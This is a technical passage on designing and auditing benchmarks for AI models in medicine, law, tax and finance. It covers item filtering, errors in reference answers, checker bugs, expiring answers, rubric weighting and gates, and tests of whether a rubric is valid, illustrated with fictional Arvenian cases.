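Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) did this with 200 medical cases in *The MedPerturb Dataset*. 100 of the cases were messages to doctors and summaries of cancer patients with their questions. They made four variants of each. One swapped the patient's gender, one removed it, one added hesitant phrases such as "sort of", and one added exclamations. The other 100 cases were written case descriptions. They turned each into a conversation between an AI doctor and an AI patient, and then into a summary of that conversation. With the originals, this made 800 texts. For each text, three medical students and four models answered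 three yes-or-no questions: can the patient manage at home, should the patient come in, and does the patient need a test, referral or other resource? No student saw two versions of the same case.

The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3 and are now old, almost never recommended managing at home. The students recommended it about 37 percentage points more often. Gourabathina and colleagues report that changes to gender and style affected the models more than the students, while conversations and summaries affected the students more. With summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often.

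The finding on gender and style is weaker than it looks. It rests on mutual information, which measures how well a reader's answer to the original predicts the answer to the variant. That measure is low for any reader who nearly always gives the same answer. A student who says yes to 50 cases out of 100 and changes five answers in each direction on the variants scores 0.53 bits. A model that says yes to only one case scores 0.08 bits, even if it never changes an answer. The models' answers on managing at home were close to this extreme. A count of changed answers would have shown whether the models or the students changed more. Gourabathina and colleagues used such a count for the conversations and summaries, where the models changed fewer answers than the students.

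The summaries also show that a variant may not be equivalent to the original case. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that the AI-written versions may have hidden or dropped clinical details, in which case the students were right to answer differently. Even gender can be relevant, since some conditions are more likely in men or in women. The researchers removed cases that involved gendered conditions or organs, but many illnesses whose odds differ by gender remain. An expert should therefore confirm that both versions in each pair have the same right answer. The team should also report separately how often answers change, because five versions of one case are not five independent items.

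### Keeping the items that models fail

As models improve, they pass most of the items in a representative set, and builders are tempted to keep only the items that current models fail. In the Arvenian firm's benchmark, that would leave 34 of the 100 items. Suppose a newer model passes 17 of these and still passes the other 66. The filtered set would separate the two models far better, because the newer model would lead by 50% to zero instead of 83% to 66%.

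The 34 remaining items no longer represent the firm's work, though. Home sales, inheritances and moves abroad account for 23 of them but only 16% of requests. Only one item is an employee's return, although these make up half of all requests.

Choosing harder tasks can sharply lower a model's score. In a chart from OpenAI, o3 scored 59.8% on the full HealthBench set and 31.6% on HealthBench Hard, a subset of challenging conversations, while GPT-4o fell from 32.0% to zero. OpenAI had also selected the full set's conversations partly for difficulty, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reported. For HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, and about a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose weaknesses. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians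 scored 59.0 and doctors scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Because the tasks were selected this way, neither score is an estimate of performance on everyday questions.

Keeping only the items that models fail also raises the share of faulty items. If 50 of 1,000 items have a wrong reference answer and a model gets 90% of the sound items right, it fails 95 sound items and the grader also marks it wrong on the 50 faulty ones. About a third of the items it "fails" are therefore faulty, and that share grows as models improve. *DatBench* (2026), which covers tests that ask questions about images, reports that every model failed the same 693 of the 1,948 items in a set about charts. An automatic check removed 335 of those as ambiguous, wrongly labelled or too blurred to read. *SABRE* (2026), which also concerns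 images, treats a model's failure as evidence that an item is difficult, not that it is valid, and requires a person to verify every item that passes the filter.

The choice of models for the filter also affects scores. Suppose the builders run a panel of eight models and drop every question that at least half of them solve. If exactly three of the other seven models solve a question, it stays if model A fails it and goes if A solves it. The remaining set therefore contains more of A's failures than it would if another model had taken A's place. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured the effect by simulating such panels on old results. On a coding benchmark, being on the panel lowered a model's score by 4.07 points when the panel had eight models and by 0.39 when it had 96.

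Using models to filter a test's questions changes the ranking of models less than their scores. Li studied the questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, that were kept in its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, after filtering by eight models and a later review. Among systems that scored at least 30% on these questions, where guessing gives 25%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than if the questions had been selected at random. The order changed much more among systems that scored close to guessing and among relatives of Llama 2, the model family that accounted for half of the filter's votes. A buyer who only wants to know which strong model is better can probably use a filtered set, provided the filter didn't rely on one of the candidates.

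A team that wants more hard items in a benchmark that still reflects real work can oversample them and record by how much. If it includes hard conversations at 3.5 times their normal rate, it can count each one 1/3.5 as much in the average to estimate the result for the whole pool. This fails if the team leaves out easy items altogether, because weighting can't account for items missing from the sample.

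## Fixing the reference answers

A single reference answer is enough when the facts in the item and a published rule allow only one result, as with a drug dose calculated from body weight or the last day for filing an appeal. *AgenticRAG* (2026) makes this distinction within FinanceBench, a set of questions on company filings. A question about a ratio has one unambiguous answer, but deciding whether a business is capital-intensive takes judgement. Two sound analysts could disagree, so a rubric suits such questions better than a stored "yes", which would make the answer look more certain than it is.

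When an answer depends on a condition, the reference answer has to include that condition. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public benchmarks in which models apply written rules to cases. One item asks who can accompany a worker to a grievance meeting. A colleague or union representative can, and a relative may be able to if the employer's procedure allows it. Another version asks who else can come, assuming the employer allows it, but its reference answer still lists the colleague and the union representative, whom the question has ruled out.

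### Two experts, a source and a date

Suppose two tax advisers separately solve the Arvenian home sale problem. One answers 5,000 crowns. The other says the tax cannot be determined, because renovation costs reduce the gain and the client hasn't said whether she had any. If she spent 20,000 crowns, her gain is 80,000, a quarter of it is taxable, and she owes 4,000. A third adviser decides that the second is right. The team can either add "I never renovated" to the client's message or accept only answers that say the tax depends on renovation costs. If the second adviser had only checked the first one's arithmetic, both would probably have missed the renovation costs.

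The team then stores more than the number:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Answer | 5,000 |
| Unit | Crowns |
| Accepted range | 4,999 to 5,001, to allow for rounding |
| Assumptions | No renovation costs; client files the notice in time |
| Source | Arvenian Income Tax Act, section 12 |
| Correct as of | 1 December 2026 |
| Solved by | Two advisers separately, with a third adjudicating |

Published solutions can sometimes replace the two experts. For 238 questions from Taiwan's bar exam, *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026) took the answer and the governing provision from two independent solution manuals and checked them against the official database of laws. Storing the provision allowed Liao to check the models' citations as well as their answers. In criminal law, 24% to 42% of the responses from four models chose the right option without citing the governing provision. The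 prompt hadn't asked for citations, and some of these responses cited nothing. But across criminal and civil law, 18% to 41% of responses chose the right option and cited only other provisions. Some of those provisions may also have been relevant, since Liao's matching was strict.

A source is useful only if it supports the answer. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026), which covers corporate and financing documents, checks whether the quotation behind each answer appears in both the original filing and the excerpt the model receives. It found 416 quotations present and 5 absent, and lists another 49 as not checkable instead of counting them as passes. Human reviewers examined all 403 questions in *FinTradeBench* (2026), including whether the evidence supported the reference answer and matched the right company and date.

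Experts also need the option to answer "cannot be determined". *What the Window Does Not Contain* drops any item that the text cannot settle. That keeps the answers sound, but the benchmark then can't test whether a model declines to answer when the text is insufficient. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) instead includes 125 questions about company filings whose answers are not on the supplied pages. Ten small open models correctly replied "not found" to between 78% and 100% of these questions. The model that scored 100% gave a correct figure with valid evidence for only 42% of the answerable questions, so a team should report both results together.

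### What a program can check

If the answer is a number, a few lines of code can compare it with the reference answer. The team must choose a tolerance that suits the work. A tax task in LegalBench accepts any answer within about 10% of the correct amount, so on a bill of $259,487 an error of $25,000 passes.

Xiao and Cai report that the same code also deleted decimal points, so it read a response of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected it. The code rejected correct answers of zero too. The reference answers themselves were correct. When Xiao and Cai fixed both faults in the code, three models went from 8 or 9 accepted answers out of 96 to between 87 and 91, and a different model came first.

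The final comparison with the reference answer also has to cover the unit, scale and period, even when the model's quotation is genuine. Nandula took the reference answers from the machine-readable tags that companies attach to figures in their filings, which give the value, unit, scale and period. A separate program, which did not see those answers, checked whether each model had quoted a real line containing its number. Across the ten models, 944 wrong answers passed this check. In 57% of them the scale or unit was wrong, as when a model reports millions as thousands, and another 30% came from the wrong column or period of the right line. In *Bad Genius* (2026), the model that grades FinanceBench answers has to reject wrong quantities, signs and units.

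When a benchmark tests agents, a program can inspect the final state of a record or spreadsheet. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench as having 100 cases set in an electronic health record, with 670 checkpoints. Programs check whether the agent made the right changes to the record, and rubrics cover its reasoning and notes.

Such a program can accept wrong answers. In one task that Xiao and Cai examined, an agent must tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. The checker gave full credit when Xiao and Cai submitted replies with the right cost but the opposite verdict on the budget. Another task requires gaps of at most one hour between appointments, but its checker allowed 24 hours. A team can catch such faults by writing its own test answers and running the checker on them. For the Arvenian item, these might include "5000.00 crowns", "5,000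 euros" and "20,000 if you miss the notice, otherwise 5,000".

### How wrong answers change scores

A program that produces reference answers can also be wrong. One such program, used for a set of 300 US tax returns, subtracted one line from another but kept negative results, which the form requires replacing with zero. For one taxpayer, it carried forward −$1,090 and calculated a refund of $387, when she owed $703. Xiao and Cai found that correcting this step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers and cut Claude Haiku 5.5's lead over Gemma 4 31B from 14 accepted answers to four.

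Wrong answers first of all put a ceiling on scores. If 100 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. They can also put the weaker model ahead, if it tends to make the same mistakes as whoever wrote the answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 900 items with sound answers | 855 | 792 |
| Truly right on the 100 items with wrong answers | 95 | 30 |
| Matches the wrong answer on those 100 | 0 | 70 |
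| Benchmark score | 85.5% | 86.2% |
| True accuracy | 95.0% | 82.2% |

In general, a model's score is (1 − w) × a + w × m, where w is the share of reference answers that are wrong, a is the model's accuracy on items with correct reference answers, and m is how often it matches the wrong ones. Here B overtakes A once w exceeds about 9%. If neither model matched any wrong answers, A would stay ahead at any error rate, though its lead would shrink.

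Reference answers are most likely to share mistakes with the model under test when a model wrote them. *What the Window Does Not Contain* keeps models out of writing reference answers because the model under test may repeat an error, and the agreement "would look like accuracy".

### The MedCalc-Bench audit

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and compute a medical score, such as the risk of hospital readmission. A response is correct if it is within 5% of the reference answer. The benchmark's builders used GPT-3.5 to match notes to questions, GPT-4 to extract the values, and scripts for 55 calculators to compute the answers. They reviewed the 1,047 test items by hand, but Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, found errors in a large share of them.

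They first had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, audit every test item five times. They gave it the notes, the question, the stored answer and how the builders had derived that answer. They counted an item as a likely error if at least four of the five runs reported a clinically meaningful fault. This flagged 279 items (26.6%), across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician on the team reviewed seven of the flags in his own field and agreed with them all.

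Some errors came from extraction. In one item, GPT-4 recorded a haemoglobin value of 17.1 as albumin, an albumin level no patient could have. The notes gave no albumin value, so the right answer was "cannot be determined". Other errors came from the scripts. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness, counted one component twice. Some questions didn't fit the patient. One asked for a sodium reading to be corrected for high blood sugar in a woman whose blood sugar was dangerously low.

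Gemini then recomputed every answer five times without seeing the stored one. Its runs agreed closely enough to give a new answer for 887 items. Of these, 220 differed from the stored answer by more than 5%, and another 66 were "cannot be determined". Together these items make up 27.3% of the test. This nearly matches the first figure, but the same model produced both, so if it misapplied a scoring rule, both would be distorted.

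Three physicians on the team worked through 50 of these 286 disputed items, one physician per item, without seeing either answer. They agreed with the stored answer on 10 and with Gemini's on 37. If the 50 are typical, about 229 of the 286 stored answers are wrong, or 22% of the test. Ye and colleagues' estimate of 27% or more assumes that the stored answer is wrong in every dispute, but neither figure includes errors among the 160 items on which Gemini's runs disagreed. The physicians also noted that many patient histories cover weeks or months while the question doesn't say which day to score, so several answers are defensible.

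These errors lowered the scores of strong models. On the 887 items, a model that always gave the recomputed answer would score about 68% against the original answers. Four leading models in February 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4%, so their scores had little room to rise. Ye and colleagues estimate that the original answers understated the accuracy of such models by 16 to 23 points.

Developers also use benchmark answers to train models. To test how the errors affect training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. They used the same 4,593 items for both copies, but rewarded one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recomputed ones. At the start, both copies got 28% of the physicians' 50 items right. Late in training, the copy trained on the recomputed answers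 averaged 51.9% and the other averaged 38.4%.

That 13.5-point gap comes from items chosen because the two sets of answers disagreed. Over all 887 items, the gap was 8.7 points, but this comparison also favours the copy trained on recomputed answers, because those answers again served as the reference. On MedQA and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench, that copy's advantage was about one point.

### An audit of 612 medical answers

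Exam questions have better reference answers, but not perfect ones. In November 2026 Nananukul and Kejriwal reported an audit of 612 questions from MedQA and three other medical benchmarks. Models did the auditing. Claude Opus 5.5 answered each question itself and then judged the stored answer, without seeing how other models had responded. A second reviewer, under instructions to defend the stored answer, re-examined every flag. Of 136 flags, 125 stood:

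| Questions | Audited | Wrong | Outdated | Another answer equally good | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models miss | 107 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| All twelve models solve | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 25 of the 125 stored answers were plainly wrong or outdated. The other 100 belonged to questions that needed rewriting or should not have had a single answer. One question that every model missed refers to a figure missing from the dataset.

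Removing all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three percentage points. The ranking stayed the same, except that two tied DeepSeek models ended up 0.3 points apart. Much of the rise came from removing 65 questions that every model had missed. Removing only those would raise a model's accuracy from 88.3% to 90.2% and could not change the ranking.

The 125 flags are about 4% of the 3,076 questions in the four sets, but nobody knows the true error rate, because the audit concentrated on questions that models found hard and no clinician has confirmed the flags. On 94 questions, at least eight of the twelve models chose the same option that the answer key marks wrong, and on 45 of these the reviewer chose it too. The answer key may be wrong, or the models may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. Models are good at finding suspect answers cheaply, but experts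 should decide which to change. Experts should also check a random sample of the answers that no model questioned.

### When answers expire

A reference answer can be right when the benchmark is released and wrong a year later. If Arvenia raises its tax rate from 20% to 25% in January 2027, the client who sells in February owes 6,250 crowns. The benchmark would then mark that answer wrong and accept one calculated at the old rate.

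Medical guidance changes in the same way. To compare opioids, doctors convert a dose into the equivalent amount of morphine. Ye and colleagues point out that older US federal guidance multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, while the current guideline uses 4.7. For a patient on 80 mg a day, the answer falls from 960 mg of morphine to 376 mg. Some states' guidance still appears to follow the old rule, so the item should state a place as well as a date.

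A team can put the date in the question ("the sale completed in March 2026"). The answer then stays right, but as the law changes, the item becomes a test of old law. If the benchmark is meant to show whether a model can advise clients today, the team should leave the date out and update the answer. Each answer is stored with its source and date, so when a section of a statute changes, the team can search for every item that relies on it.

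After a correction, the team has to decide what to do with old scores. Xiao and Cai recommend regrading saved responses if the question is unchanged and the reference answer was simply wrong. If the team adds a missing fact or rule to the question, models must answer it again. They must also answer again after a change in the law, because their old responses may have been right at the time.

Anyone reporting a score should therefore name the version of the benchmark. MedCalc-Bench's developers began releasing revised versions in November 2025, and Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the test items and their annotations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.6% on the original and 80.5% on version 1.2. Anthropic had published a score of 54.4% for the model without saying which version it used.

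## Writing a rubric and turning it into a score

When good answers can differ, responses can't be graded against a single stored answer, so experts have to specify what a response should contain. PRBench, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, is a useful example because its rules for this are unusually explicit. Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 600 finance tasks and 500 legal tasks, with 19,356 criteria in total. The lawyers needed a law degree, and the finance experts needed a master's degree, the CFA qualification or at least six years in the field.

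The experts contributed questions that they or their clients would ask. In one, a bank wants to know how to keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum, without selling assets in a hurry, if government bond spreads jump and lenders demand more collateral. The rubric gives 10 points for stating the formula for the ratio and 7 for recommending borrowing arranged in advance.

### PRBench's rules for criteria

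Each PRBench rubric has between 10 and 30 criteria, which should be correct, non-overlapping, complete as a set, atomic, objective and self-contained. An example set in the fictional country of Arvenia shows what each rule prevents. An employer dismisses a warehouse worker by text message without first giving her the written warning that Arvenian law requires. The law gives her 30 days to file a claim, and she asks what she can do.

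| Rule | A rubric that breaks it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "States that she has 60 days to file" | Change 60 to 30 |
| Non-overlapping | "Gives the 30-day deadline" and "Warns her to file within 30 days" | Keep one of them |
| Complete | Nothing about the missing warning | Add a criterion for it |
| Atomic | "Gives the deadline and suggests legal aid" | Split it in two |
| Objective | "Explains her rights well" | "States that she can claim lost wages" |
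| Self-contained | "Gives the correct deadline" | "States that she must file within 30 days" |

The last rule matters most when the grader isn't a lawyer, because a criterion worded as "the correct deadline" would require the grader to look up Arvenian law. Overlapping criteria distort the score, since a response that omits the deadline loses points for it twice. The experts didn't always manage to follow the rules. One criterion in the bank's rubric isn't atomic, because it gives its 10 points only if the response states all four steps on a list.

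The expert sets a weight by first choosing one of six levels and then a number within that level. Akyürek and colleagues expect this to make the weights more consistent than choosing a number directly.

| Level | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | The response is inadequate without it |
| Important | +4 to +7 | Makes the response clearly better but isn't essential |
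| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | Nice to have |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | A minor fault or an irrelevant tangent |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | A significant error in a response that is still broadly valid |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | Makes the response invalid, harmful or unethical |

A second expert then reviewed each task and sent the author edits and comments, while software checked the criteria against the rules. Finally, experts who hadn't written the task marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", based on whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and they agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

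That is a good result, but with nearly 18 criteria per task, a typical rubric still has about one disputed criterion. The result is also weak evidence that the rubrics are complete, because a reviewer will usually approve a sensible criterion but may not notice that another is missing. A better test of completeness would be to have a second expert write a rubric for the same task without seeing the first, then compare the two.

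### From verdicts to a score

Suppose a model answers the warehouse worker, and the grader gives these verdicts:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| States that she must file a claim within 30 days | +10 | met |
| States that the dismissal was unlawful without a written warning | +8 | not met |
| Advises her to keep the text message as evidence | +5 | met |
| Mentions free legal aid | +3 | not met |
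| Says that she has to return her work clothes before she can file | −6 | met |

For a negative criterion, "met" means that the response contains the fault. The response therefore earns 10 + 5 − 6 = 9 points. The positive weights add up to 26, so the item score is 9/26 = 0.35. As in HealthBench, the model's overall score is the mean over all items, or zero if that mean is negative.

The clipping comes after the averaging, and this order affects the score. If the model commits the fault on a second item with the same weights and earns no positive points, it scores −6/26 = −0.23 on that item, and its mean over the two items is 0.06. Clipping each item first would raise the −0.23 to zero and the mean to 0.17, so the harmful answer would score the same as a blank one.

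Akyürek and colleagues also use a formula that rescales the total according to where it falls between the lowest and highest totals the rubric allows. Here the lowest is −6 and the highest is 26, a range of 32 points. A total of 9 is 15 points above the lowest, so the rescaled score is 15/32 = 0.47.

The rescaled score doesn't depend on how the expert phrases a fault. The last criterion could equally read "Does not say that she has to return her work clothes first", with a weight of +6. The same response would then earn 15 of 32 points, and its ordinary score would rise from 0.35 to 0.47. The rescaled score is 0.47 under both phrasings. It also works when every criterion is negative, which leaves the ordinary formula with no positive points to divide by. Akyürek and colleagues sort their criteria into categories such as legal accuracy and practical utility, and on some tasks a category has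 only negative criteria, so they use rescaled scores to compare models within a category.

The drawback is that a blank response gets credit for the faults it avoids. On the Arvenian rubric it would score 6/32 = 0.19, and on a rubric with as many penalty points as positive ones it would score 0.50. The ordinary formula is better for a headline score, because a score of zero then means the response earned nothing.

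In late 2025, Akyürek and colleagues tested 20 models, using OpenAI's o4-mini as the grader after checking its verdicts against experts'. According to Scale AI, GPT-5 Pro had the top scores on the full set, with 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the hard subset, the half of the tasks on which the tested models did worst, the best scores were 0.39 and 0.37. Muse Spark 1.3 now leads Scale Labs' leaderboard in both fields, with 59.5 out of 100 in finance and 61.6 in law. Anyone comparing new scores with old ones should check that both cover the same set of tasks, since the best scores in 2025 were 12 or 13 points lower on the hard subset than on the full set.

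Longer responses didn't necessarily score higher in the 2025 tests, even though each extra remark has a chance of meeting another criterion in an additive rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models wrote responses nearly twice as long as those of the best performers.

### When small merits outweigh a dangerous error

A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to do about back pain. Ibuprofen could cause serious bleeding, so the rubric gives −10 for recommending it. It gives +10 for suggesting paracetamol, and +3 for each of ten useful extras, such as keeping active and knowing which symptoms need a doctor. The positive weights add up to 40.

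Response A includes everything on the list but adds that ibuprofen is fine if the paracetamol doesn't work. It scores (40 − 10)/40 = 0.75. Response B suggests paracetamol, includes four of the extras and doesn't mention ibuprofen. It scores 22/40 = 0.55. A pharmacist would choose B, but A scores higher because four extras are worth more points than a warning about internal bleeding.

| Scoring method | Response A | Response B |
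|---|---|---|
| Additive, with a penalty of 10 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Additive, with a penalty of 30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Gate: the error sets the item to zero | 0 | 0.55 |
| Separate scores | 1.00 for helpfulness, unsafe | 0.55 for helpfulness, safe |

Increasing the penalty changes the method least, but the right size depends on the rubric. A penalty of 30 works here, but on a rubric with 120 positive points, an otherwise perfect response would still score 0.75. Only a penalty at least as large as the sum of the positive weights guarantees that a response's strengths can't outweigh the error.

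A *gate* does this directly by failing the whole response. FrontierFinance has one for using the wrong filing, and Med Evidence Bench has one for safety-critical errors. Gates suit errors that nobody would defend, but a single grader mistake can then fail a sound response. If a rubric has five gates and the grader wrongly triggers each of them 2% of the time, it will fail about 10% of sound responses. A gate that sets the score to zero also gives a dangerous answer the same score as a refusal, although the refusal does less harm.

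Both remedies lose much of their effect when scores are averaged across responses. Even with a gate, a model that gives 99 perfect responses and one that could kill the patient scores 0.99, which beats the 0.97 of a model that makes a trivial omission in every response. The builders should therefore report how often each model makes a dangerous error separately, alongside the average.

The Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark (CSEDB) partly does this by scoring safety separately. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 30 indicators, 17 for safety and 13 for effectiveness. A committee of clinicians and technical specialists agreed on them over three rounds of consultation. Each indicator is weighted from 1 to 5 according to the severity of the consequences. Specialist physicians developed and reviewed 2,069 questions for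 the indicators.

Eight of the safety indicators concern absolute prohibitions, such as the ban on giving codeine to a child, and a response scores 1 if it complies and 0 if it doesn't. The other nine need judgment, so a response can get partial credit. In a case about drugs for a patient with kidney disease, three rules might be worth 5, 4 and 3 points, and a response that satisfies only the first scores 5/12 = 0.42. The model's score is the weighted average over all its cases. If a model handles ten routine cases of weight 1 perfectly and scores 0 on one emergency of weight 5, its plain average is 10/11 = 0.91, but its weighted average is 10/15 = 0.67.

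Six models tested in May and June 2025 averaged 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness. The five general-purpose models all scored lower on safety than on effectiveness, which a combined score would have hidden. The sixth, MedGPT, scored highest on both, with 91.2% for safety and 86.1% for effectiveness. Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, employs the paper's first author and several of its other authors, so an independent test of that result would be useful. DeepSeek-R1 was both the grader and one of the models tested.

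A safety score is also an average, so it can hide a model's weak areas. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.96 on not discouraging essential vaccinations but 0.48 on taking account of severe allergies. Asking each question only once also doesn't show how bad a model's occasional lapses are, and a patient could receive one of them. Wang and colleagues had each model answer 60 of the cases ten times and looked at the worst of the ten answers. By that measure, MedGPT's score fell by about a third and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by two-thirds.

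### Fixed checklists and 100-point scales

PRBench lets the number of criteria vary with the task. For ClinConsensus, the set of Chinese medical cases, Zheng and colleagues gave every case 30 criteria worth one point each. In a pilot, most cases had needed 28 to 32. Shorter lists missed core content, and longer ones included minor details.

A fixed rubric length makes cases easy to compare, but simple cases then need padding with general criteria, such as those about communication or disclaimers, which are easier to meet. Responses from 11 models met 60.2% of the general criteria that recur throughout the benchmark, but only 38.8% of those about the medical content of the case.

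Zheng and colleagues added a threshold to stop responses from earning credit for a few scattered criteria. A response that meets fewer than ten criteria scores zero. One that meets ten scores 1/21, and each further criterion adds 1/21, up to a full score at 30. The researchers chose ten because it was about the physicians' average. But the median physician response met only nine, so at least half of the physicians' responses would score zero.

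GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria but scored 32.9% with the threshold, and the other models' scores fell by similar amounts. The scoring formula produces most of this gap on its own, so the gap doesn't support Zheng and colleagues' inference that many responses pick up isolated points without reaching ten. GPT-5.2 met 15.6 criteria per case on average. If every response had met exactly that many, comfortably above the threshold, the score would have been (15.6 − 9)/21 = 31.6%, slightly below the actual 32.9%.

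A response can also meet the threshold with any ten criteria, so it can pass without mentioning the symptom that should send the patient to hospital. Omitting that symptom lowers the score only as much as omitting a disclaimer.

The quality of an argument in a long document doesn't divide neatly into yes-or-no questions. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents that write financial research reports, instead marks each report out of 100 on a rubric made for that task. The rubric usually has four to six main qualities split into 12 to 16 parts. A grader can then give 6 points out of 10 to a risk analysis that is sound but thin, rather than having to mark a criterion as met or not met. But two graders may well disagree about whether the analysis deserves a 6 or an 8, and a developer learns less from a 6 than from a list of missing points.

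The rubric makes up 80% of the final score. Another 10% is the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to, and the last 10% reflects how authoritative and recent the sources are. A report that earns 90 on the rubric and 80 for its sources, but has no citations that support its statements, still scores 72 + 0 + 8 = 80. A bank would probably reject that report, so citation support is a good candidate for a gate.

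### Whether a model can write the rubric

Experts' time is the main cost of all these designs, so builders are tempted to let a language model write the criteria. In their survey, Chen and colleagues note that PRBench's experts worked without a language model's help, and they describe the high cost as the main reason for research into automatic methods.

The most direct evidence on professional questions comes from Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. They took 105 conversations from HealthBench, which already had physicians' rubrics, and had three models each write a rubric from the conversation alone. They then told GPT-5.6 Terra to edit its own responses, changing as little as possible, until the responses met every criterion in a model-written rubric. If that rubric covered the same things as the physicians' rubric, the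 edited responses should also score higher on the physicians' rubric.

Editing responses to satisfy model-written rubrics hardly helped them meet the physicians' criteria. With rubrics by Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the three models, the edits gained a net 11% of the physician criteria that the original responses had missed. With rubrics by Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. A developer who improved a model against such a rubric could therefore raise its score with little improvement by physicians' standards.

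Making responses worse had a much larger effect. When GPT-5.6 Terra edited its responses to fail every model-written criterion, the responses no longer met 55% to 70% of the physician criteria they had met before. Skalnes and colleagues conclude that model-written rubrics are mainly useful for noticing when responses deteriorate, such as after a developer changes a system's instructions. The drop was so large partly because a response that fails every criterion is bad in ways that almost any rubric would catch. Breaking one criterion at a time is a fairer test, and about half of those edits lowered the score on the physicians' rubric. When the edits fixed one failed criterion at a time, only 13% to 18% raised it.

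The physicians' rubrics are also imperfect. A physician's own response outscored a deliberately poor one on them only about 60% of the time. Edits that satisfied the physicians' rubrics also barely raised scores on the model-written rubrics. So the two kinds of rubric measure different things, but the experiment doesn't show which leaves out more of what patients need.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used people's preferences between two responses as an outside standard. Their 1,147 pairs come from general chat, coding and science tasks, not professional work, and they deliberately kept many pairs in which the worse response was longer or better formatted. Language models that wrote their own rubrics chose the preferred response about 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With rubrics written by people, accuracy was 27 points higher. The models were good at checking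 explicit instructions but missed requirements a person would take for granted, such as places to rest on a walking tour for elderly visitors.

*RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates two faults in model-written rubrics. Some omit an essential criterion, so an error goes unchecked, and others are so vague that a wrong answer passes. For the Arvenian worker, a rubric might omit the deadline or include only "Mentions a deadline", a criterion that a response wrongly telling her she has 60 days would meet. *Xpertbench* (2026), whose experts write 15 to 40 weighted criteria per task, raises the concern that when a model supplies the criteria, the grader may reward responses written in its own style over sound professional work.

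*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) found that rubrics a model wrote from the question alone had little of the clinical detail in human-written ones. Showing the model existing rubrics for similar questions brought its rubrics somewhat closer to the human ones. Experts and models can also share the work. For ICBCBench, financial experts drafted each rubric, GPT-5.4 refined it, and at least three other experts reviewed the result. It makes sense for experts to draft first, because an expert who starts from a model's draft will tend to correct its criteria and may never think of any it missed.

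A team that can't afford experts for every item could have them write rubrics for a random fifth of the items, and have a model write rubrics for all of them. On that fifth, the team can check whether both sets of rubrics rank the candidate models in the same order, and whether the model-written rubrics catch the dangerous errors that the experts' rubrics catch. If the model-written rubrics miss some, the experts' time is best spent on the negative criteria.

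## Testing whether the rubric works

A rubric can fail to separate good answers from bad ones even if every criterion in it is correct. Suppose a response to the dismissed Arvenian worker meets all the positive criteria in her rubric but also advises her to sign the employer's settlement offer before filing, which would end her claim. The rubric has no criterion about settlements, so the response gets full marks. The lawyers who wrote the rubric knew the law but hadn't tested the rubric on a response they already knew to be bad.

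Dixit and Hosseini (2026) make the same point about medicine in *Are We Grading Properly?* Having a physician write the criteria may ensure that they are clinically correct, but it doesn't make them a valid measure. A team has to test their validity separately, before release.

### Eight kinds of fault

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults in 85 rubrics into eight kinds. Three experts criticised the rubrics in their own words, GPT-5.2 proposed categories based on their criticisms, and the experts revised the categories over four rounds until they found no new faults. The rubrics covered areas including general instructions, coding and research, but the same faults can occur in rubrics for professional fields. Each kind of fault also suggests a test that is easy to run.

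| Fault | Professional example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "Explains the loan's risks appropriately" | Have two experts grade the same responses separately |
| Non-atomic | One 10-point criterion for the deadline, the court and the fee | Split it and regrade |
| Ungrounded | "States the current tax threshold correctly", with no figure or source | See whether a layperson can grade it |
| Misaligned or rigid | Requires the Latin name of a skin condition when the patient asked whether to see a doctor | Grade a good answer by an expert who hasn't seen the rubric |
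| Missing criteria | Nothing about emergency signs in a rubric on a child's fever | Remove that advice from a good answer and see whether the score falls |
| Hackable | "Lists at least ten risks of the merger" | Submit ten trivial risks |
| Low signal | Every criterion for a contract review is one that any response would meet | Grade a good review and a poor one |
| Redundant | "Recommends a blood test" and "Says the patient needs blood work" | Delete one and see whether anything changes except the points |

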